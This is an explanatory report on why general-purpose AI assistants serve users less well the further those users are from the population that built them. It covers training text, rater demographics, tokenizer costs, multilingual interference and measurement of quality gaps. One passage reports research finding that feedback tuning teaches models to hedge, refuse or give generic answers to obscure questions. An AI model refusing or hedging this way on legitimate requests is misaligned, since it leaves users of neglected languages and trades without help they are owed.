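# How the quality and value of general-purpose AI fall off for users far from its training population

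## What is a value gradient, and whose use are AI assistants built around?

A general-purpose AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks on almost any subject. Developers train it mostly on text from certain languages and places, then tune it on the judgments of certain people, so how well it serves someone depends partly on who that person is. Suppose a software tester in Seattle asks, in English, for a letter demanding the return of a rental deposit, and a maize trader in Kano, in northern Nigeria, asks the same assistant for the same letter in Hausa. The assistant's underlying model has learned from a great deal of English writing about American tenancies (guides, court forms, forum threads) and from much less Hausa writing on any subject. The tester will probably get a letter that cites the right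 state law, while the trader may get one in stiff Hausa that cites a rule from another country.

The *value gradient* is the decline in what a user gains from an AI system as the user gets further from the population its developers built it around. The *centre* is the set of languages, places, kinds of work and habits of use best represented in the system's training, feedback and testing. "Value gradient" is a descriptive label for a subject that researchers study under names such as multilingual gap, digital divide and jaggedness (uneven ability across tasks that look equally hard to a person). "Value" here does not refer to moral values or to the value functions of reinforcement learning, which estimate future reward.

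Users can be far from the centre in language, location, sector or usage pattern, and a person can be close in one and far in another. A lawyer in Nairobi who writes flawless English about Kenyan land law is close to the centre in language but far from it in location. A roofer in Seattle shares the tester's city and language but is far from the centre in sector, because roofers write down little of what they know.

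Usage pattern covers how often people use an assistant, which features they switch on, and whether they push back on a poor first answer. OpenAI measured one aspect of this in a paper on what it calls the capability overhang. It counted reasoning tokens, which are the words or parts of words a model writes while working on a problem before it answers. The typical power user used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user. Among more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as many per person as the lagging ones.

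In the March edition of its Economic Index, a running study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for everyone else. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 once the analysts also controlled for model, kind of use and country. Longer-standing users may have learned by doing, but the difference may also reflect selection, since people who got little out of Claude had left before they could be counted. Claude itself also judged which conversations had succeeded.

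### Quality and value

A *quality gap* is the difference in measured performance between two groups of users on comparable tasks. If an assistant answers 90 per cent of exam questions correctly in English and 70 per cent in Hausa, the quality gap is 20 percentage points. *Counterfactual value* is what a person achieves with the assistant minus what they would achieve without it. The value gradient concerns counterfactual value, but most of the available measurements are of quality gaps.

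Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, give counterfactual value a formal shape. They call it utility and define it as the change in a person's capability that comes from using an AI system:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of measured indicators, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember later, for one person with one goal in one setting at one moment. The "before" term can be what the person could do before ever using the system, in which case U measures lasting change, or what they could do unaided at the same moment, in which case U measures immediate help. Counterfactual value, as defined above, uses the second of these as its baseline. U can be negative, for instance when people rely on bad answers or lose a skill.

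Quality can fall with distance from the training population while value rises, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lawyer marks the deposit letters out of ten and gives the assistant's letter 9 in Seattle and 6 in Kano, a quality gap of 3 points. Without the assistant, the tester in Seattle would have copied a template from a tenants' website and scored 8. The trader in Kano, with no Hausa template to copy, would have scored 2. If both send the assistant's letter unchanged, the tester gains 1 point and the trader gains 4. But if the Hausa letter invokes a law that does not apply in Kano and the lawyer gives it 1, the trader would have done better without the assistant. People with few alternatives can gain a lot from a middling answer, but they are often the least able to check whether an answer is wrong.

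A quality gap between two groups of users is good evidence of a value gradient if both groups would do about equally well without the assistant, and weak evidence otherwise. Quality is also much easier to measure than counterfactual value, because measuring a quality gap requires a test and two sets of questions, while measuring counterfactual value requires people who do the same task without the assistant.

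Averages can hide a gradient of either kind. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this distributional concealment and illustrate it with a hypothetical company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports a score of 89 per cent on a programming test and 32 per cent faster completion of work tickets, and the usual evaluation reduces these to a single recommendation to deploy. But senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who will use the software each stand to gain or lose different things. They propose reporting results for each combination of user, goal and setting. Their position paper, which draws on 28 documented deployments, is useful here for its definition, but it does not measure how utility changes with distance from any centre.

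### Three stages, each with its own centre

The first stage of building an assistant is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In the process, it picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument. The *training population* is the people and places whose writing makes up most of that text.

*Post-training* turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In its classic form, people write sample answers for the model to imitate. Raters then choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers adjust the assistant until its answers score well with that second model. They can also use ordinary users' conversations and ratings. The raters and users whose judgments and behaviour shape the model at this stage are its *feedback population*.

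*Evaluation* is the testing that developers and outsiders do before and after release. It affects the model only indirectly, because developers work on the weaknesses their tests expose. A weakness in a language that nobody tests can therefore persist for years.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that AI improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. The choice of raters and training tasks therefore matters more than it once did. Some of this later training needs no raters, because a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct. This favours trades whose work can be checked this way.

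### The text

English's share of the web is far larger than its share of the world's speakers. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) puts it at nearly half of all web pages, counted by URL. The languages of wealthy countries also have plenty of pages, but languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have too few, even some with hundreds of millions of speakers. Specialists call a language with little digital text or labelled data a *low-resource language*, however many speakers it has.

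A count of URLs is only a rough guide to what a model was trained on, because a page can hold anything from a single line to a whole novel. Developers also discard pages they consider poor, repeat the ones they like, and add books, computer code and text generated by other models. They can deliberately raise a language's share, too. The training mix may therefore be more or less English than the web, and it is impossible to tell which from the World Bank's figure.

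### The raters

The fullest account of Anthropic's raters is old and comes from a 2022 paper in which the company described the people behind an early assistant. *Decoding Alignment (2025)*, a survey of what AI developers disclose about their data and values, draws on that paper. All the raters were in the United States. Anthropic hired them mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where it looked for the most prolific workers, and later added others from Upwork, another marketplace. About 68 per cent were White, roughly 80 per cent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 per cent had an undergraduate or master's degree.

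No comparable figures exist for later models. In its 2024 documentation for Claude 3, Anthropic stated only that it worked with "several data work platforms", which engage the people who choose between outputs, grade them and try to provoke unsafe ones. The 2025 documentation for Claude 4 has a similar sentence. Neither document shows whether the raters still live in one country or which languages they read. The 2022 profile may be badly out of date, so it is not a reliable description of who tunes Claude now.

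*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how hard it is to collect feedback from a broader range of people. In late 2023 the researchers had 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries and living in 38, talk to 21 language models and score the replies. They ran 33 separate country studies on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and set quotas to give each region of the world a similar weight. They also recruited samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, which shifted the total back towards those two countries. The final sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Much of the difficulty was that Prolific's workers outside the US and the UK come heavily from Europe and North America. A laboratory with more money could recruit elsewhere, but one that used the same platforms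 without quotas would presumably get a less diverse sample than PRISM's.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic also invited Claude users to talk to an automated interviewer over one week in December 2025. It heard from people in 159 countries and 70 languages, a far wider reach than any panel of raters described above. But the participants already used Claude and chose to reply, and they talked about their hopes and fears for AI rather than telling a developer which of two Hausa answers is better.

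### The tests

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of public AI tests that are in English, but the famous ones tend to be. Mondal and Bhardwaj name GLUE and HumanEval among the benchmarks central to the field's progress. GLUE tests the understanding of English sentences, and HumanEval consists of programming problems with instructions in English. There are also many multilingual tests, some translated from English and some written from scratch in the language they test.

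When a test relies on human judges, it again matters who they are. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas? (2026)* asked 61 people to compare ways out of moral dilemmas, some proposed by humans and some by three recent models. Fifty-six were nationals of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia or South Africa, and the other five were from Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Korea and Romania. All 61 had a university degree. This is a narrow group to judge what counts as a good moral compromise, since the answer depends so much on culture.

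*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual test of AI risk, has each answer rated by three people who live in the place concerned and know it from experience. Recruiting this way left few raters. India has twelve, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, and Singapore has fifteen, nine for Malay and six for Tamil. With four raters to a language, one person's taste can move the result. Every rater also had to be fully bilingual in English, which excluded Tamil speakers who know no English and so depend most on the quality of the Tamil.

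Even when the judges are diverse, a single score can hide their differences. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI evaluation, gives the example of InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI presented with one "win rate" against its predecessor. If most of the judges come from one country, such a number mostly reflects that country's preferences.

### The users

The people who use AI assistants today are a much broader group than the people who have rated them. OpenAI reported in August that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT (*From asking to doing*, 2026). In June, it reported that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). India had 100 million weekly users in February, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming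 OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026). That was about one in eight weekly users worldwide, second only to the United States.

A country can account for a large share of total AI use even if its use per person is low. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the Anthropic report of September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, against 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The United States had 21.6 per cent of all use in Anthropic's country figures from the same month, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A later Anthropic brief put India's share at 5.8 per cent that November, still the second largest. By mid-2026 Australia had moved to the top of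 the per-person ranking with a score above 6, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*.

The two companies describe opposite trends. Anthropic's March report found that Claude use had become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent. OpenAI found that ChatGPT use was spreading. Its relative growth since July 2023 was fastest in Africa and Asia, and Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the per-person rankings in the second quarter of 2026. Both findings can be true, since the products attract different people. OpenAI's measures also make late-adopting countries look better. A country that goes from 10,000 users to 200,000 has grown twentyfold but may still have very few, and a rise in rank doesn't show how far a country is behind the leaders. Bengio and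 colleagues estimated in February 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, while adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America was probably still below 10 per cent. Income and internet access explain part of this gap, and language itself appears to hold some people back.

Claude's users disproportionately have technical jobs. For the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their activity. Roughly 30 per cent of these users had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and 23 per cent were managers, compared with 7 per cent. Few were drivers, cooks or builders, and only 12 per cent were women. The sample excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in about three weeks, so it probably overstates the share of heavy technical users. But conversation data also suggest a technical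 user base, since computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer service in February 2026.

ChatGPT's consumers look more like the general public, and the resemblance is growing. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined OpenAI's published files, which classify a million consumer requests a month. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5 per cent of requests in July 2024 to 4.6 per cent in September 2026, and work of all kinds fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent. People with typically feminine first names sent 51.8 per cent of requests, up from 42.2. The share from users aged 65 and over tripled, but only to 2.7 per cent. Some of the apparent decline in technical work comes from gaps in the files. As OpenAI notes in *Signals individual data* (2026), they omit business accounts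 and Codex, its coding agent, and so probably understate technical use.

OpenAI also excludes from these files users who have opted out of training, so the files roughly cover the people whose conversations it is allowed to train on. If those conversations strongly influence tuning, the people whose feedback shapes ChatGPT could now be far more international than the American raters of 2022.

### What the laboratories do not disclose

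Outsiders cannot check whether that has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish a percentage breakdown, by language or country, of the text behind their leading models. Nor do they publish how many people now rate answers, where those people live, which languages they work in, or how much weight their judgments carry relative to automated grading and the behaviour of ordinary users. The companies publish far more about usage, but those figures cover only people who already use their products. OpenAI's regional figures exclude the countries where ChatGPT does not operate.

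Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real-world use. Researchers elsewhere can use the analyses that laboratories choose to release, which often address the laboratories' own questions, or public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude use and the company collected the data for them. For the most part, though, researchers cannot see the training mix or the list of raters that would define the centre directly, so they have to estimate a user's distance from it using proxies such as the amount of text online in a language or a country's use per head.

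## Why does quality fall for users far from that population?

Quality can fall for users far from the training population for at least five reasons. The model may have learned from too little text in the user's language or about the user's town. Its tokenizer, which splits text into units called tokens, may break the user's script into many small pieces. The language may have to share the model's limited capacity with a hundred others. The model may have learned the fact the user needs in another language and be unable to recall it in the user's own. And few people like the user may have judged the model's answers. Researchers can study tokenizers and recall across languages without an AI lab's help, so there is good experimental evidence on both, but the evidence on feedback is much thinner.

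### Scarce and messy text

Models learn common facts better than rare ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the research on this, using "long-tail knowledge" to mean whatever seldom appears in training text, such as rare diseases, local statutes and most things written in small languages. In pretraining, each passage slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) so that the model predicts that passage better. A fact that appears ten thousand times adjusts them ten thousand times in roughly the same direction, but later text on other subjects can undo the adjustments from a fact that appears only five times.

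A model can also do well in training without learning the rare fact. Badhe and colleagues give the example of predicting the occupation of a person born in eighteenth-century France. "Peasant" is a good guess, and it improves the model's score even though it is wrong about that particular person. This is one reason why assistants tend to answer obscure questions with something fluent and typical instead of admitting ignorance. A deposit letter that cites the wrong country's law is the same kind of error.

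Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) showed the effect of frequency directly in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained models from scratch and added invented facts to the training text, for instance that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. When a fact was never mentioned, the models scored at about chance on multiple-choice questions about it. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of mentions. Going from 10 mentions to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each missing page lowers accuracy more for a topic with little text than for one with a lot.

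Scarcity affects English speakers too. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60 per cent of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant symptoms.

Models also learn less from a given amount of text in some languages than in others. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that writers of Arabic and Hebrew can include or omit vowel marks, and that many South Asians write their languages in both a native script and Latin letters. A model therefore sees the same word in several forms, with fewer examples of each. Some scripts also take more storage. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and an Arabic letter two, while a single written unit in Hindi can consist of several three-byte characters. A developer who trains a model on equal numbers of bytes of English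 and Hindi therefore gives it less content in Hindi.

### Why a developer may leave the gap alone

Pretraining reduces a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, averaged over everything in the training set. If we sort the text into groups and write p for each group's share and L for its loss, the average is

L(average) = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

where the shares add up to 1. A group that supplies a thousandth of the text has about a thousandth of the influence on the average, and so on the direction in which training moves the parameters.

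The same sum applies to a finished product if p is a group's share of traffic and L is its error rate. Suppose Hausa accounts for 0.1 per cent of requests and a developer can cut errors in Hausa by 10 percentage points. The average error rate falls by 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 point. Another project would cut errors by 0.1 point for the group that sends 90 per cent of requests, lowering the average by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 point. By this measure the second project counts for nine times as much, although hardly anyone would notice it and many Hausa speakers would notice the first.

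A developer who optimises the average will therefore choose the Hausa project only if it costs less than a ninth as much as the other. This can happen even if everyone involved cares about Hausa speakers. A routine test would probably also miss damage to Hausa answers, because an update that makes them 10 points worse raises the average error rate by only 0.01 point.

The averaging argument is weaker in practice than its arithmetic implies. Many improvements help every group at once. As errors at the centre become rare, work on neglected groups offers larger gains by comparison. Developers can also give small groups more weight, for example by repeating text in small languages during training. And people who mainly use languages other than English together make up a majority of ChatGPT users. The argument applies best to individual small languages and to narrow trades and places. There the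 effect can also reinforce itself, because people who get poor answers use the assistant less, which keeps their share of traffic small.

### Tokenizers

Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model. In the usual method, called byte-pair encoding, a program starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in a rarer script stay in fragments.

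Suppose a request takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in another language, and a company pays $2 per million tokens to use the model. A million requests cost the company $200 in English and $600 in the other language. A context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 120,000 tokens holds 1,200 of these messages in English but only 400 in the other language. Models write one token at a time, so if the answer is also three times as long in tokens, the user waits about three times as long. People on free or flat-rate plans don't pay the extra cost directly, but the companies building services for them do.

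In 2023 Petrov and colleagues named this ratio the tokenization premium and found that it reached about 15 for some languages. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) showed that the disparity carried over to what commercial providers charged. Tokenizers have improved a great deal since then. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) used recent models' tokenizers to count the tokens in professional translations of the same 123 news documents. The table gives the number of tokens needed per token of the English original.

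| Language | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Depending on the tokenizer, the median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English. Anthropic's Claude 5 models needed 1.45 times as many for French and 1.15 times as many for Chinese. French needs more tokens than Chinese on most of these systems, so closeness to English does not guarantee a low token count. The same news story takes 14 times as many tokens in Khmer as in English with Mistral's tokenizer, but 2.4 times as many with Google's.

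A developer can reduce the number of extra tokens a language needs by changing its tokenizer. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) reports that Hindi needed 7.5 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-2 and GPT-3, 4.8 times as many with the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 1.6 times as many with the one for GPT-4o, which GPT-5 also uses. But with the GPT-4o tokenizer, Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia, still needed 5.9 times as many tokens as English, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 8.1 times as many.

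In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) tested 19 African languages on 11 tokenizers and found that all of them needed more tokens per word than English on every tokenizer. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the ratio to English ranged from 1.35 for Hausa to 8.92 for N'Ko, a West African script. But comparing tokens per word overstates the gap for languages that pack more meaning into each word than English does. Somide's ratio for Amharic is 7.36, while Churchill and Skiena got 5.91 for whole sentences with the same tokenizer, so Somide's cost estimates for Amharic are probably about a quarter too high. The comparison between tokenizers is more reliable, and the Amharic ratio fell from 7.36 on GPT-5's tokenizer to 2.47 on Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer.

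Long conversations increase the difference in cost. Many services send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so costs rise quickly, and some providers charge more per token for long inputs. Serval simulated an assistant on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose input price doubles beyond 200,000 tokens. The French conversation reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, French cost 2.8 times as much as English.

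It is much less clear whether fragmented text also makes answers worse. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with exam accuracy in 16 African languages, for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but the trend was statistically significant in only 24, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. Languages with little training text tend to have both a fragmented vocabulary and poor answers, and Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of fragmentation from that of scarce training text.

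Somide found practically no correlation (0.04) between the token premium and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. Wolof has a low premium, but GPT-4o averaged only 37 per cent in it, while Amharic has a very high premium and got 59 per cent. Somide concludes that accuracy depends on the amount of training text, but had no figures for how much Wolof or Amharic text OpenAI used. With 15 languages, the study could also have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. Its results conflict less with those of Lundin and colleagues than they appear to, since none of the five subjects in the latter's GPT-4o results shows a significant trend after correction. Tokenizers clearly raise costs, but their effect on accuracy is probably small compared with the effect of missing training text, at least for large models.

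### Many languages in one model

All of a model's languages share a fixed number of parameters. Sharing can help, because a model that has learned one Bantu language can learn the next more easily. But as more languages share a model, its performance on each can decline, which researchers call the *curse of multilinguality*. According to Shani and colleagues, the decline is worst for languages with little text and languages very unlike the others. When a model is trained on very different languages together, an adjustment that improves predictions in one often worsens them in another. Adding related languages helps with a low-resource language, but may reduce performance on languages that already have plenty of text.

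Badhe and colleagues describe a possible mechanism for this drop in quality. Models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Frequent patterns get the clearest representations, while rare ones share the remaining space and interfere with each other and with the frequent ones.

Outsiders can measure the trade-off in a model's vocabulary. Serval trained a series of tokenizers on French and English text, all with 50,000 tokens, and varied only the proportion of French. Going from no French to 25 per cent cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from 25 to 75 per cent reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3 per cent and made English text 3.8 per cent longer. A modest share for a neglected language gave most of the benefit with little harm to English, but even modest shares add up when a hundred languages use the same vocabulary.

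It is unclear how much the curse of multilinguality still matters in the leading models, because the main studies that Shani and colleagues cite date from 2020 to 2024 and today's largest models have far more capacity for languages to share. Sharing between only two languages seems to do no harm. Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic model predicted text slightly better than models trained on either half of its data alone.

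### Facts that stay in one language

Models often can't answer a question in one language if they learned the answer in another, though bilingual people usually can. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, translating each question into the other 11. German Wikipedia, for example, has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which did best overall among the models of early 2025, could answer in another language only 65 per cent of the questions it got right in the original one. The rate was 100 per cent from German to Indonesian and 23.5 per cent from Portuguese to Japanese. Larger models had learned more facts, but beyond a certain size they were not much better at recalling them in another language.

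A shared alphabet matters even between unrelated languages such as German and Indonesian. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After adjusting for how hard the questions were and how well each model understood the language of the question, they found that models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question was in the same script as the source of the fact. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference.

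A small part of the gap comes from failing to recognise names. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the name of the person or place in its original script, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others. Some of the rest of the gap may come from the questions themselves, because an obscure name may have no agreed spelling in another script, and even a well-informed human might not recognise it.

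Tests like these can't show how often a model saw a fact in each language, since a fact missing from the Japanese Wikipedia may still appear on Japanese websites. The invented facts of Gaber and colleagues get round this. They trained models on equal amounts of English and a second language, and mentioned each of 2,048 facts 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted the equation

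accuracy in A = α + β(A) × mentions in A + β(B) × mentions in B

and took the ratio β(B)/β(A) as the value of a mention in the foreign language relative to one in the language of the question. A ratio of 100 per cent would mean that it makes no difference which language a model learns a fact in. With 360 million parameters, the ratio was 0.9 per cent for English and Arabic and 1.9 per cent for English and Russian. With 7 billion parameters it rose to 5.9 per cent, which means that about 17 foreign mentions were worth one native mention.

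To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. To the model, the two versions of "bicycle" were as different as "bicycle" and its Arabic translation. Knowledge did not transfer between the copies (the ratio was −2.6 per cent, effectively zero). When the researchers tied half of each token's internal representation to that of its counterpart, the ratio rose to 82.7 per cent. Separate tokens are thus enough to prevent knowledge from transferring, even between two languages with the same grammar and culture. This also fits the importance of script, since languages with a common alphabet share many tokens.

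These models are tiny by current standards, and the larger one did better. The commercial models that Goldman and colleagues tested carried over most of what they knew. Frequency may help reconcile these results. A fact that English websites mention thousands of times will be available in Arabic even at 17 to 1, while one with a dozen mentions may not be. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also found limited transfer in a model trained further on Persian text from which the experimenters had removed every mention of certain people and things. It scored 39.9 per cent in Persian on facts it could have carried over from English, against a baseline of 26 per cent.

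Sometimes a model has learned a fact but fails to recall it when asked. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked models questions in 17 languages and had them reason before answering, either in the language of the question or in another. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 or 7 points, depending on the test, and reasoning in English raised it by 9 to 12. Accuracy rose by 15 or 16 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language itself. One of the two tests used only facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested, so even knowledge available in the user's own language can be easier for a model to recall in a different one.

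### Do models reason in English?

If models handled every question in English internally, a user writing in Hausa would depend on two hidden translations, from Hausa into English and back. Researchers have looked for signs of this with the *logit lens*, which converts the model's state at an intermediate stage of its computation into words as if it were the final stage.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied it to Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English, and found that English words often appeared halfway through the model's processing, even when neither the question nor the answer was in English. The paper favours the explanation that the model's concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, not that the model literally translates into English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found the same tendency towards English in several later models.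 It was weakest in Aya, which had a more multilingual training mix, so the tendency may well reflect the training text.

The pattern extends to mathematics. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave school problems in 11 languages to versions of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They cut off the written reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. The models had often worked out the answer before they wrote it down, and their internal steps in other languages looked much like those in English, especially for languages with plenty of text. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how early correct answers appeared, the largest model scored 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. Part of that difference may come from the models' poor written Swahili, since the researchers made them write their reasoning in the language of the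 question.

Evidence of this kind shows what goes on inside a model but not whether it affects the model's behaviour. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested this by intervening on AI agents that use software tools. These agents tended to translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. After controlling for text length, removing the English step made behaviour less consistent across languages in the models that did this most. Simply asking for reasoning in another language did not work. When told to reason in the language of the task, Google's Gemma did so in under 1 per cent of cases where that language had a non-Latin script.

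A model's reliance on English therefore seems to help users of other languages as well as introduce bias. A skill learned mainly from English text can serve a Bengali speaker, although greater consistency across languages doesn't guarantee correct answers. The model can also fail when it puts an answer into the user's language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined word translation in 108 language pairs and found cases where the model had represented the right concept internally but failed to produce the right word. It tested only single words, so how often whole answers go wrong this way is an open question. Models also don't do all their internal processing in English. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) notes that studies of individual artificial neurons find a mixture of shared and language-specific activity that changes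 from layer to layer. Nearly all this work uses open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the internal states of Claude or ChatGPT.

### Few raters

If very few of the comparisons that raters make in post-training involve Hausa or Nigerian tenancies, the model trained to predict their choices has to score answers in those areas based on comparisons about other things. It may give a Hausa letter a high score for features that American raters liked in English letters, such as a friendly opening. It may also fail to lower the score for faults that any Hausa speaker would see.

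Tuning on human feedback plausibly contributes to the drop in quality, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Badhe and colleagues argue that this feedback comes from small datasets dominated by common topics, and that tuning on it teaches models to hedge, refuse or give generic answers when a question is obscure. They also cite research in which models followed instructions less well and produced unsafe content more often in low-resource languages. However, scarce pretraining text could cause the same failures. Isolating the effect of feedback would require tuning copies of one model on the same number of ratings from different populations, then comparing how well the copies serve each population. Bandarkar and colleagues showed that training after pretraining can matter. In their work, a few hundred extra examples of careful reasoning about foreign names slightly improved recall across scripts,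 though the examples came from another model rather than human raters.

### Hard languages or poor design?

Some languages might be inherently harder for a model to learn. A Finnish or Turkish word can take many forms, each rarer than the few forms of an English word. Early studies supported this idea. Shani and colleagues describe a 2018 study of 21 languages in which models did worse on languages whose words take more forms. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form.

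Shani and colleagues argue in their survey that performance gaps between languages mostly come from developers' choices and rarely reflect intrinsic difficulty. They blame tokenization, the allocation of data, and interference between languages in a shared model. Standard tokenizers split words without regard to grammar, so the same ending is broken up in several different ways. The gaps shrank when researchers used tokenizers that split words between their meaningful parts. They shrank again when researchers corrected for the extra bytes some scripts need, so that each language supplied a comparable amount of content. After both corrections, complex word forms predicted performance much less well than earlier work had suggested.

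The experiment with two copies of English supports them, since it produced a severe failure to share knowledge between two equally difficult languages. The falling token premiums for Hindi and Amharic also support them, because neither language has changed.

But the survey does not settle the matter. It contains no new experiments, and many of the studies it draws on measure how well a model predicts text, which Shani and colleagues say is an imperfect guide to how useful the model is. They also acknowledge that this research poorly represents the languages with the least text. In most of the studies the gaps shrank but did not disappear, and what remains could be intrinsic difficulty or a design flaw that nobody has corrected for yet. Some of the causes the survey calls "design choices" are also not fully under developers' control. For example, a developer can decide how much weight to give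 Wolof text but cannot train on Wolof books that nobody has written.

In a second experiment, Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace Arabic words with English tokens, so that the two languages no longer had separate vocabularies. The value of a foreign mention rose from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent of a native one, but tying the tokens together between the two copies of English had brought it close to 100 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from real differences between Arabic and English, or only from the crudeness of translating word by word.

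## How is the gap between users measured, and what distorts the measurement?

Researchers usually measure a quality gap by giving a model comparable questions in English and another language and comparing its scores. They report the gap in one of three ways. The *difference in points* is the English score minus the other score. The *relative score* is the other score as a percentage of the English score. The *ratio of error rates* is the share of wrong answers in the other language divided by the share in English.

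Suppose a model gets 94 per cent of questions right in English and has a relative score of 87 per cent in another language. It then gets about 82 per cent right in that language (0.87 × 94). Its error rate rises from 6 to about 18 per cent, so a user of that language gets a wrong answer about three times as often, an increase that the relative score can obscure.

One gap can be larger than another by one measure and smaller by a different one. The first row of the table repeats the example above, and the second describes an invented weaker model. The other two use results from *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) on school mathematics problems.

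| Model and language | English score | Other score | Difference in points | Relative score | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 94 | 82 | 12 | 87% | 3.0 |
| Weaker model | 50 | 38 | 12 | 76% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 99.6 | 98.4 | 1.2 | 99% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 97.6 | 90.0 | 7.6 | 92% | 4.2 |

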